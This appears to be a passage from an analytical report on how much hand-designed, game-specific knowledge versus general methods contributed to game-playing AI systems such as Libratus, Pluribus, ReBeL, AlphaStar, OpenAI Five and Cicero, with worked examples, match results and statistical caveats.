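Marcus wrote that AlphaZero would have to retrain from scratch for a board of another size. Wu later trained a single KataGo network on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19 and under several versions of the rules. This took deliberate design, including summaries of the board that adjust to its size. Marcus also expected that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. MuZero later handled both with AlphaZero's tree search, but it planned without the rules, so it needed more structure than the Atari program and less supplied knowledge than AlphaZero.

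Structure can be built in without being task-specific. DeepMind wrote the tree search once and used it for three games, so using it for a fourth game of the same kind would take almost no extra work. Marcus's example of a different kind of game was poker, for which the designers of DeepStack (2017) had to build in a related but different set of structures.

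## Did the poker programs win through general methods or poker-specific work?

Poker programs need different structures from Go programs because players cannot see each other's cards. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. If everyone else folds (gives up), the remaining player wins the pot; otherwise the best five-card hand wins. In the no-limit version, players may bet any amount up to all their chips.

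Three programs beat professionals at poker between 2016 and 2019. A team based mainly at the University of Alberta built DeepStack, and Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon built Libratus and Pluribus. All three used versions of the same core algorithm, which isn't limited to card games, but they also depended on choices people made specifically for poker.

### Why hidden cards break ordinary search

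Ordinary search works in chess because a position's value doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) show why ordinary search fails when information is hidden, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%, and all three choices then earn zero on average.

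A program that searches one move ahead and looks up those averages finds zero for every choice, so the search gives no basis for choosing the 40-40-20 mixture over any other. If the program played rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, an opponent who noticed could always play paper and win 0.6 points per round on average. The value of playing rock therefore depends on how often the program plays it, just as a bluff in poker stops working if a player bluffs all the time.

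Poker programs therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average to the best possible opponent.

### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimization finds approximate equilibria through self-play. At each decision, the program calculates what every available action would have earned. An action's regret is that amount minus the average earned by the program's current mix of actions. The program adds up these regrets over many simulated hands and chooses each action in proportion to its total, ignoring actions with negative totals.

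In this invented example, the program faces a bet after putting in 100 chips. It starts by choosing each action a third of the time.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in hand 1, when the opponent is weak | −100 | +200 | +500 |
| Regret, compared with an average of +200 | −300 | 0 | +300 |
| Results in hand 2, when the opponent is strong | −100 | −200 | −500 |
| Regret, compared with −500 | +400 | +300 | 0 |
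| Total regret | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Probability in hand 3 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

After the first hand, raising is the only action with positive regret, so the program is certain to raise in the second hand, and it loses 500. After that it mixes all three actions. Any single mixture may be poor, but in two-player games of this kind the average mixture over all hands approaches an equilibrium.

The procedure needs only the rules of the game, and the main improvements to it are also general. In *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides of a 2020 thesis talk, Brown gives the example of a choice between three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The third action makes the first look excellent by comparison in the opening round, so CFR+, a leading version of the procedure, needs 471,407 rounds to settle on the best action. Giving later rounds more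 weight cuts this to 970.

### Shrinking the game

The algorithm cannot handle no-limit hold'em directly because the game is too large. The two-player version has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with just under 10^14 for the fixed-bet version, which researchers had essentially solved by 2015. Researchers usually used abstraction, solving a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical.

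*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus, describes two kinds of abstraction. Action abstraction limits the bet sizes the program considers, so it might treat a bet of $101 as $100. Card abstraction groups similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush. For the last round of betting, Libratus's precomputed strategy sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

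Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus's techniques use no expert knowledge or human data and "are not specific to poker". Algorithms grouped the hands and chose some of the early bet sizes, but most bet sizes were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, based roughly on those used by earlier leading programs. In his thesis slides, Brown is more critical of abstraction, writing that it "requires extensive domain knowledge" and is difficult to extend to other games. This describes the work more accurately, because somebody has to decide what makes two poker hands alike before an algorithm can group them, and that decision is no use in another game.

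Abstraction also left programs with large weaknesses. Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, or mbb. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico lost to four professionals by 91 mbb over 80,000 hands. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that an opponent with full access to their strategies could win more than 3,000 mbb from leading programs built on abstraction. A test program that distinguished every hand but still rounded bets lost up to about 2,400 mbb, so rounding alone could make a program do worse than folding every hand.

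### Libratus and search during play

Libratus used abstraction to compute a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, and followed it for the first two rounds of betting. From the third round on, and sometimes earlier, it computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand without grouping any cards.

The new solution had to fit the blueprint, since an opponent could otherwise exploit the gap between them. In the more detailed game that Libratus was solving, it therefore let the opponent choose, for each possible hand, between playing on and taking the amount the blueprint estimated the hand was worth. Libratus then looked for a strategy that made playing on no better than taking that amount. When a human bet an unexpected amount, Libratus added that bet to the game and solved it again. In a small version of poker, this method's exploitability was 119 mbb, compared with 1,465 mbb for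 the best method of rounding the bet to a size already in the game.

Brown and Sandholm tested how much search helped Libratus by playing versions of it against Baby Tartanian8, another of their programs, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb per hand, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with unlikely actions removed | +18 ± 21 |
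| Blueprint and full search | +63 ± 28 |

Without search, an enormous amount of precomputation produced a program about as good as the previous champion. Search added about 70 mbb, but it took its estimates of what each hand was worth from the blueprint, so the test does not show what search could have done without poker-specific abstraction.

Libratus also had a module that repaired the blueprint overnight during its match against professionals. The module looked for first-round bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from any size in the abstraction, computed responses to some of them, and added those that were ready by morning. The professionals were in effect showing the program its gaps, which is a form of human input, but they contributed only the bet sizes. The program worked out the replies by regret minimization. The tests against Baby Tartanian8 do not measure how much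 these repairs helped.

### DeepStack's learned estimates

DeepStack had no blueprint and instead solved the game to the end of the current betting round each time it had to act, using a neural network to estimate the value of later play. When information is hidden, as in rock-paper-scissors, a position has no fixed value, so the network was given the probability of every private hand for both players, along with the pot and the shared cards. It then estimated what each hand was worth.

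The training used no human games. The team generated 10 million random situations in which four shared cards had been dealt, then solved them using 175 years of processor-core time. They trained a network on the solutions and used it to help solve a million situations from one stage earlier.

Moravčík and colleagues describe DeepStack as needing little domain knowledge, but several of their choices came from poker. They used measures of hand strength to sort hands into 1,000 groups before passing them to the network. They drew the pot sizes in the training situations from a distribution similar to that of older poker programs. They also limited the search to folding, calling and a few bets, such as half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's chips.

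The list of bets seems to have mattered little. The team tried three lists against an opponent designed to find weaknesses, and the opponent lost to DeepStack by roughly 380 to 480 mbb each time, with margins of error too wide to rank the lists. The choice of training situations probably mattered more. Brown and colleagues compare learning from random poker situations to learning Go from randomly placed stones, and write that DeepStack used handcrafted features and expert knowledge to narrow the range of situations.

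### The matches

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb per hand) | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 44,852 | 492, or 486 after adjusting for luck | Over 4 standard errors from zero, or over 20 after the adjustment |
| Libratus, January 2017 | Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
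| Pluribus, 2019, one copy against five people | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | p = 0.028 |
| Pluribus, 2019, five copies against one person | Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias | 10,000 | 33 | p = 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the program were no better than its opponents.

DeepStack won by the largest margin, and 10 of the 11 players who finished all 3,000 hands against it lost by a statistically significant amount. But its opponents were probably the weakest. Brown and Sandholm point out that they were not specialists in two-player no-limit poker, whereas Libratus played four of the best. DeepStack's opponents also had less prize money at stake. Only the top three won prizes, and the largest was 5,000 Canadian dollars, while the four who played Libratus shared $200,000, most of it divided according to their results.

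Short poker matches give almost no information about skill unless the results are corrected for luck. DeepStack's best opponent won 515 mbb per hand in chips, but by the luck-adjusted estimate he lost 70. The correction compares the outcome with DeepStack's own estimates from before each card was dealt.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its p-values come from one-tailed tests of only whether the program was better. A two-tailed test of the match against five people would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The match with five copies also favored Pluribus, so it was probably stronger than its opponents, but by an uncertain amount.

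### A strong program for under $150

Six-player poker is much larger than the two-player game, and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Yet according to Brown, training Pluribus cost less than $150, while training Libratus took 3 million core hours and about $100,000. Carnegie Mellon University puts Libratus at around 15 million core hours and Pluribus at 12,400, so Libratus used roughly 240 to 1,200 times as many core hours, depending on which estimate for Libratus is used. Pluribus also needed only 28 processor cores during play.

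Most of the reduction in computing needs came from better search. Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which is infeasible early in a six-player hand. Pluribus stopped after a limited depth and let each player choose among several ways of playing the rest. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that limiting the search this way cut the computation and memory required by "probably at least five orders of magnitude". They suspect that giving more weight to later training iterations made learning about three times as fast, and that skipping bad actions more effectively doubled its speed.

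Ideas can sometimes replace a great deal of compute. Any university could have run a 64-core server for eight days years earlier, so hardware had not held the field back. One reason for the delay was the annual competition between poker programs, which allowed entrants only two processor cores and a few seconds per hand. Teams spent over $10,000 on training and neglected search during play.

The $150 covers only the final training run, not the researchers' salaries or the years of earlier experiments, including those for Libratus. Pluribus also still grouped cards and bets. But depth-limited search and faster regret minimization are methods for games with hidden information in general, and most of the human work behind the low price could be reused.

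### Taking the poker knowledge out

Brown and colleagues' 2020 program, ReBeL, used less poker-specific engineering than earlier programs. It turns a game with hidden cards into one without them. In a simple example, two players each receive one card from a 52-card deck but may not look at it. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. A referee looks at the player's actual card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for that card. Both players can then update the probability of each card. For instance, if a player announced that they would always fold a three, a raise rules out a three.

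The new game is strategically identical to the old one, but all players have the same information. A position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A program can therefore train by self-play and search, much as AlphaZero did, and learn from situations that come up in its own games instead of ones its designers chose. In a game with no hidden information, ReBeL becomes an algorithm similar to AlphaZero.

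ReBeL beat a top professional by 165 mbb, with a standard error of 69, and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb, with a standard error of 4. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb. A program with most of the poker knowledge removed could therefore still beat a specialist program, but by a much smaller margin than Libratus had. ReBeL also learned Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Programs of this type still needed people to supply the rules, and as of 2020 they limited bets to a fixed set of options.

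*Student of Games* (2021) applied one algorithm to chess, Go, two-player no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive. The algorithm combined guided search, self-play and game-theoretic reasoning. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best previous program for Scotland Yard. It played chess and Go strongly but did not match AlphaZero, so it was weaker than specialised methods at the games they handled best. Each game still needed its own rules, encoding of what the players see and do, and training run.

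The method also breaks down in games with much more hidden information than poker. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown explains that a hold'em player can have only 1,326 different pairs of private cards, few enough for a program to track the probability of each. Omaha poker, with four private cards, has 270,725 combinations. In Stratego, where each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, the number is close to 40 factorial, or about 10^48, which is too many for the poker methods to handle.

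### What was search worth?

In a 2024 talk reported by VentureBeat, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Over the previous three years, he had scaled up these programs 100-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 100,000-fold increase takes about eight years, or about sixteen if the increases in model size and training length multiply.

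The figure must be an extrapolation, since nobody trained a blueprint of that size. Brown's (2026) lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, illustrate the importance of planning with results from a medium-sized poker game, so the figure may not apply to full hold'em. Like the huge ratios that Davidson and colleagues calculated for Minerva, it may also reflect the weakness of the alternative as much as the strength of search, because a larger blueprint that still rounds its opponents' bets improves slowly.

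Brown has also said that search in poker and Go was "always relatively domain specific", in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023). This is compatible with the Libratus paper's statement that its techniques were not specific to poker, because the two statements refer to different kinds of generality. Libratus's search would work for other two-player games with exact rules and few hidden possibilities, but it would not help a program write an essay or prove a theorem.

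Search is therefore best counted as general within a class of problems. Researchers could not simply apply Go's tree search to poker, and they needed years to find a version that worked with hidden cards. Adapting that version to Liar's Dice and Scotland Yard then took much less time, and the same ideas also worked in chess and Go. The card groups and bet sizes used with it were useful only in poker.

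## What did people supply to the systems that won at StarCraft and Dota?

The poker programs drew much of their strength from looking ahead during play. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five instead each used a neural network that chose actions directly from its observations, thousands of times per game, without search. This made training harder, because no search corrected the network's early mistakes, and a network that starts with random play almost never finds a sensible plan. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar on human games and kept its play close to them. OpenAI used almost no human games and instead rewarded its system for about 20 kinds of event that usually lead to a win.

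### Copying human players

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Players can't see most of the map unless they have units nearby.

AlphaStar chose among about 10^26 possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind first trained it to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then in 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before learning anything from games of its own, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

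DeepMind also extracted from each game a summary of the player's strategy, called z. It lists the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and everything the player had produced by the end. AlphaStar received z as an extra input, so it learned how people play when they follow a particular plan.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Two other signals kept AlphaStar near human play. Training penalised it when its choices drifted from those of the version that only imitated people, and also rewarded it for following a z taken from a human game. One of these rewards depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and AlphaStar's, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If the human built two workers, a barracks and a refinery, and AlphaStar left out the refinery,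 the distance would be 1.

Vinyals and colleagues use aircraft to explain why this helps. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Without guidance, it would give up on them before learning how good they can be. Following a human plan that includes aircraft makes it practise with them. In its test against the public, AlphaStar received no z and chose its own strategy.

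### The league

In games like StarCraft, strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent trained only against itself can cycle through them without improving. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents together for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that beat the whole group. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of all 12 agents, which produced almost 900 opponents. The main agents played more often against opponents they lost to.

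The league is a general method that improved the agents' play. In a simplified test, main agents training without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The exploiters began as copies of the imitation-trained agent and were sometimes reset to it, so this gain depended partly on human games.

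### AlphaStar without human data

DeepMind used the same simplified test to measure what human data contributed.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation-trained agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z and its rewards | 1,540 |

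A program that never acts scores 0 on this scale, and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418, so AlphaStar without human data was worse than an opponent designed for beginners. Starting from human play and then training freely added only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the later gain came from keeping AlphaStar close to human strategies throughout training.

The 1,391-point gap between the table's first and last rows would be smaller on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings follow the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their league, a 400-point lead means an expected score of 73%, compared with 91% in chess. The gap would then be about 600 points on the chess scale, which is still very large.

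The test also covered only one map, one pairing of races and 10 billion training steps. Each agent in the full run processed about 190 billion steps, at the speed Vinyals and colleagues report. DeepMind wrote in its second *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019) that a system without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies, but it did not report a full-length attempt to train one. AlphaGo Zero overtook its human-taught counterpart within a day, but it could learn from better moves found by search, and it had far fewer moves to choose from than AlphaStar. There is strong evidence that human data saved a great deal of compute in StarCraft, but weaker evidence that no amount of compute could have replaced it.

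How much AlphaStar learned from human games depended on the design of its network. As DeepMind added general components such as a transformer, the win rate of the agent trained to imitate human games rose from under 10% to 87% against the game's "elite" built-in opponent. DeepMind also gave AlphaStar the opponent's hidden information during training to help it judge who was ahead, which raised its win rate in another test from 22% to 82%. The network components and the use of hidden information would both work for other games that people can simulate.

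### Camera, clicks and complaints about speed

DeepMind's first public matches took place under conditions that favoured AlphaStar. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the system beat both TLO and MaNa 5–0, playing only Protoss on a single map. TLO normally played Zerg. AlphaStar also received the properties of every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera to see them one screen at a time.

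DeepMind argued that speed had not decided the matches. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But these averages don't measure speed in the few seconds of a battle when it matters most, and many human actions are repeated key presses that do nothing. Five days later DeepMind added a note that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had raised his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

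AlphaStar then lost a live game to MaNa, playing with a camera for the first time in public. A commenter in the StarCraft forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) suggested that the headline should instead give the score as 10–0 for the version that saw the whole map and 0–1 for the one that didn't. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* made the same point.

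DeepMind pointed out that the camera version had trained for only seven days and had nearly matched the other version in internal ratings. Those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so they are weak evidence of how it would do against people. Its one loss to MaNa is also weak evidence because it was a partly trained prototype, especially since MaNa had already played five games against other AlphaStar agents.

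For the next test, DeepMind consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's publisher, and set new conditions that required AlphaStar to use a camera and take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. These actions could each count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap allowed up to 792 counted actions per minute. Playing Protoss, AlphaStar peaked at 587 effective actions per minute, compared with 1,814 for its human opponents, though its average was slightly higher, at 187 against 165.

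DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the official online ladder.

| Race | Rating | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It played on four of the ladder's seven maps because Blizzard had changed the others shortly before. Vinyals and colleagues note that anonymous games do not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated matches. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

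DeepMind's tests of the limits partly support its view of speed. Halving the permitted rate of actions barely changed AlphaStar's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, and cutting the rate to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,392, perhaps because faster agents spent their training on controlling individual units instead of learning varied strategies. But these games were against other AlphaStar agents, so they do not show how much speed helps against people. With the camera limit, the imitation-trained agent beat the built-in opponent 87% of the time, compared with 96% without it.

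The remaining complaint is about precision, which a cap on the number of actions does not limit. Vinyals and colleagues accept that AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. TLO judged that AlphaStar's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". He had helped set the limits and co-authored the paper, so he was well informed but not independent.

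Canaan and colleagues cite an opposing argument by Haomiao Huang that the research was meant to solve practical problems, so an agent that finds and uses its advantages is doing what its designers want. That is a good reason to build such a system, but it doesn't help determine whether AlphaStar won by planning better than people. The ladder test is much more informative on that question than the January matches.

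### How reward shaping can go wrong

OpenAI's system trained on Dota 2 by playing against itself, so it could not learn from human games what a good plan looks like. People filled that gap with reward shaping, which helps but can also fail.

An agent stands on square 0 of a corridor and receives 1 point for reaching square 4, which ends the game. To encourage it, a programmer adds 0.1 points for every step forward. Walking straight to the end earns 1.4 points. Stepping forward and back for 100 steps earns 5, so the best strategy is to keep pacing and never finish.

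Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, avoids this. The programmer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. Suppose that γ is 1, that squares 0 to 3 have potentials of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the potential is 0 once the game is over. A step forward still earns 0.1 at first, but a step back now costs 0.1, so pacing earns nothing. The last step costs 0.3, which cancels the earlier bonuses, and walking to the end earns exactly 1 point.

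This works for any choice of potentials. Over a whole game, the extra rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting position, which is the same for every strategy. The choice of potentials can speed up or slow down learning, but it doesn't change which strategy is best.

### What OpenAI rewarded

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Every player controls one hero, which grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the rewards, of which these are the most important:

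| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | The hero who gains it |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
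| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

Members of the OpenAI team chose these numbers at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. Some entries reflect fairly detailed judgements. The reward for health, for example, drops by about 0.56 points between full and half health and by about 1.44 between half health and zero.

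OpenAI adjusted the rewards in three further ways. It subtracted the opposing team's average from each hero's reward, so that whatever helped one team hurt the other. As the game went on, it shrank every reward except the one for winning, to 60% of its value after ten minutes and about 22% after thirty, because strong heroes collect far more late in a game. It also shared rewards among teammates using a number called team spirit. If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gives the earner 0.76 and the others 0.06 each, while a team spirit of 1 gives all five heroes 0.2. OpenAI started team spirit at 0.3, so that heroes first learned to fight, and raised it to 1 during training.

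Berner and colleagues modelled the Dota reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that that method's guarantees do not apply. The reward for gold shows why, since a hero keeps it even after losing the gold. The reward for health follows the potential-based pattern, because a hero who loses health loses the points.

One side effect was that, at one stage, all five heroes gathered in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases. Fighting together brought quick rewards, even though it meant giving up resources elsewhere. OpenAI responded by penalizing heroes for being in the wrong part of the map. A later test suggested that the penalty had made little difference, so this piece of human work may have been unnecessary.

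In another case, a team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The team thinks training missed this improvement because the total shaped reward stayed about the same.

### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI also ran a small experiment in which the reward depended only on whether the system won or lost. The team measured playing strength with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The system reached 155, far above the 105 or so of a hand-written program that could beat beginners. It needed much more play to reach that rating than the version with shaped rewards, and it was weaker early in games.

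This suggests that shaping mainly reduced the compute needed, but the experiment stopped far short of the version that beat the world champions, which scored 254. The run also seems to have kept OpenAI's scripts for buying items and choosing abilities, and so still relied on human knowledge of Dota. OpenAI did not estimate how much more training a system without shaped rewards would need to beat professionals, which would show how much the hand-chosen rewards helped.

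### Scripts and missing heroes

In the final system, hand-written rules still decided which items a hero bought, which abilities it improved, which items it kept ready for use, and how the courier delivered purchases. Berner and colleagues give mainly historical reasons for this. They began with scripts for much of the game and gradually handed decisions to the network, but each transfer took engineering work and sometimes damaged training, and they stopped once the system was strong enough. During training, the scripts varied purchases at random, using figures on what people usually buy. Those figures were the only human game data in the system.

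OpenAI Five could play 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. In experiments limited to early training, learning with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, so compute does not seem to have been the main obstacle to adding more. The experiments did not measure the work of supporting each new hero.

The small pool also helped OpenAI when the teams chose their heroes. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the network's predicted chance of winning with each one. With all 117 heroes there would be more than 10^16. A program then picked heroes by assuming that the opponents would make the best possible replies. In the first game against the world champions, its estimate of OpenAI Five's chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first choice. Although this is the system's own estimate, it suggests that the restriction gave OpenAI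 Five an advantage as well as simplifying the programming.

The argument over the interface in Dota was different from the one over StarCraft. A Dota player controls a single hero, so Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, thought that actions per minute would matter less than precise movement and exact knowledge of every health bar. Canaan and colleagues quote an article that called these advantages "basically cheating". They also quote a researcher, Mike Cook, who saw the system interrupt spells faster than seemed humanly possible, even with its reaction delay. OpenAI replied that making the system read the screen would have multiplied the cost of training many times over, and that it wanted to study strategy, not vision. It did not test how much weaker the system would have been with less information.

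### Changing the game during training

OpenAI trained its Dota system for ten months while its programmers changed the system's design and the publisher updated the game. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed a procedure it called "surgery" to transfer a trained network to a new version of the game or a larger design.

To add a new input, for example, the programmers set all the new connections to zero, so the enlarged network played exactly as before. Training then gradually strengthened the connections that turned out to be useful. New actions needed more care. When the network first took over deciding whether to use buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for gold, it made worse choices than the script had, and its whole strategy began to adapt to the mistakes. The team therefore introduced such changes in a small share of games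 and slowly increased that share.

They performed more than 20 of these operations. One of them moved the system to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against the world champions.

Surgery was an inefficient way to train. After the match, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch with the finished software, which took two months and about a fifth of the compute. The new network beat the champion version in over 98% of games. This is a rare measurement of how much compute development work can save, since most of the original compute was used while people were still working out the right inputs, settings and rules. The second network still depended on that work, because the code it started with included all the lessons of the first ten months.

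### The matches and the public games

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the main Dota tournament. In the days before, the team had repeatedly changed a training setting by hand, hoping for a late improvement. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings. From October 2018 to February 2019 the system won all ten of its private games against three professional teams, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0.

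OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those, it won about 99.0%. Only 29 teams beat it, but Canaan and colleagues report that one of them won ten games in a row. Like the ring trick against KataGo, this suggests that a system far above average human strength can have a weakness that a few people learn to exploit repeatedly.

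By the time of the OG match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 7 × 10^22 calculations. This includes only the updates to the network, which were about 30% of the cost. OpenAI estimates that the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota in total.

### What could be used again

Vinyals and colleagues sort their methods much as this report does. They consider the network components, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the league applicable to many other problems. Imitation works only with many recorded human examples. Steering an agent with a summary of a human plan is a general idea, but choosing to put build orders and units in the summary took knowledge of StarCraft.

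OpenAI trained its Dota system with an existing algorithm and with Rapid, a large-scale training system it also used to teach a robot hand to handle objects. The reward weights, the scripts and the encoding of about 16,000 facts about the game state were useful only for Dota.

Neither paper reports moving a system to a different game, so we can't tell how much human work another game would have required. DeepMind came closest to a transfer test when it used one method for StarCraft's three races, which have different units and need different strategies. It trained a separate AlphaStar network for each race, and all three reached the top league. But each network learned from human games played with its own race, and the same people had prepared the inputs, limits and plan summaries for all three.

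## How much of Cicero's success at Diplomacy came from its hand-designed parts?

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, learned from human games, as AlphaStar did. But Cicero also needed them because it had to cooperate with people, who would only work with it if its messages and moves made sense to them.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. On each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at once. An attack on a defended region usually fails unless another unit supports it. That unit can belong to another player, so players who make no agreements rarely make much progress. No agreement is binding, so players have to judge who might break a promise.

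Self-play is less reliable in Diplomacy than in Go or two-player poker, because copies of one program can settle on habits that no human player shares. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), who introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, point out that even unlimited compute would not guarantee a strategy that works with people. Their earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people. About a day of computation made up for the lack of human games in Go, but possibly no amount would in Diplomacy.

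### One turn of Cicero

Cicero first predicts what every player will do. A network trained on human games estimates how likely each order is, given the board and Cicero's conversations.

A network trained only to imitate human players is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which such a network gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, although England had never agreed to this, and the network gave Belgium an 85% chance. People usually write such messages after a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

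Cicero therefore corrects the predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL. It assumes that players want a high score but also tend to play as people usually do, and looks for the strategy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

where u is the expected score, τ is the prediction from human games, D measures how far π strays from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best strategy gives each order a probability proportional to τ · e^(Q/λ), where Q is the order's expected score.

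As an invented example, suppose people choose a cautious order 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold order's expected score is 0.05 higher. The planner predicts the bold order 15% of the time if λ is 0.1, and 94% of the time if λ is 0.01. Cicero uses a range of λ values for other players because how closely they stick to habit is uncertain. For its own orders it uses a small λ of 0.003, so it mostly plays the best order it can find but leans towards orders that fit its messages.

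Next, Cicero chooses an intent, which consists of the orders it plans to give and the orders it aims to get the other player to give. For the other player, it picks the orders that help Cicero most among those the person might plausibly choose. A language model then writes a message to match the intent, such as a request for support into Bulgaria, and a series of filters rejects bad messages. Cicero repeats this process whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its own orders from the latest intent when the turn ends.

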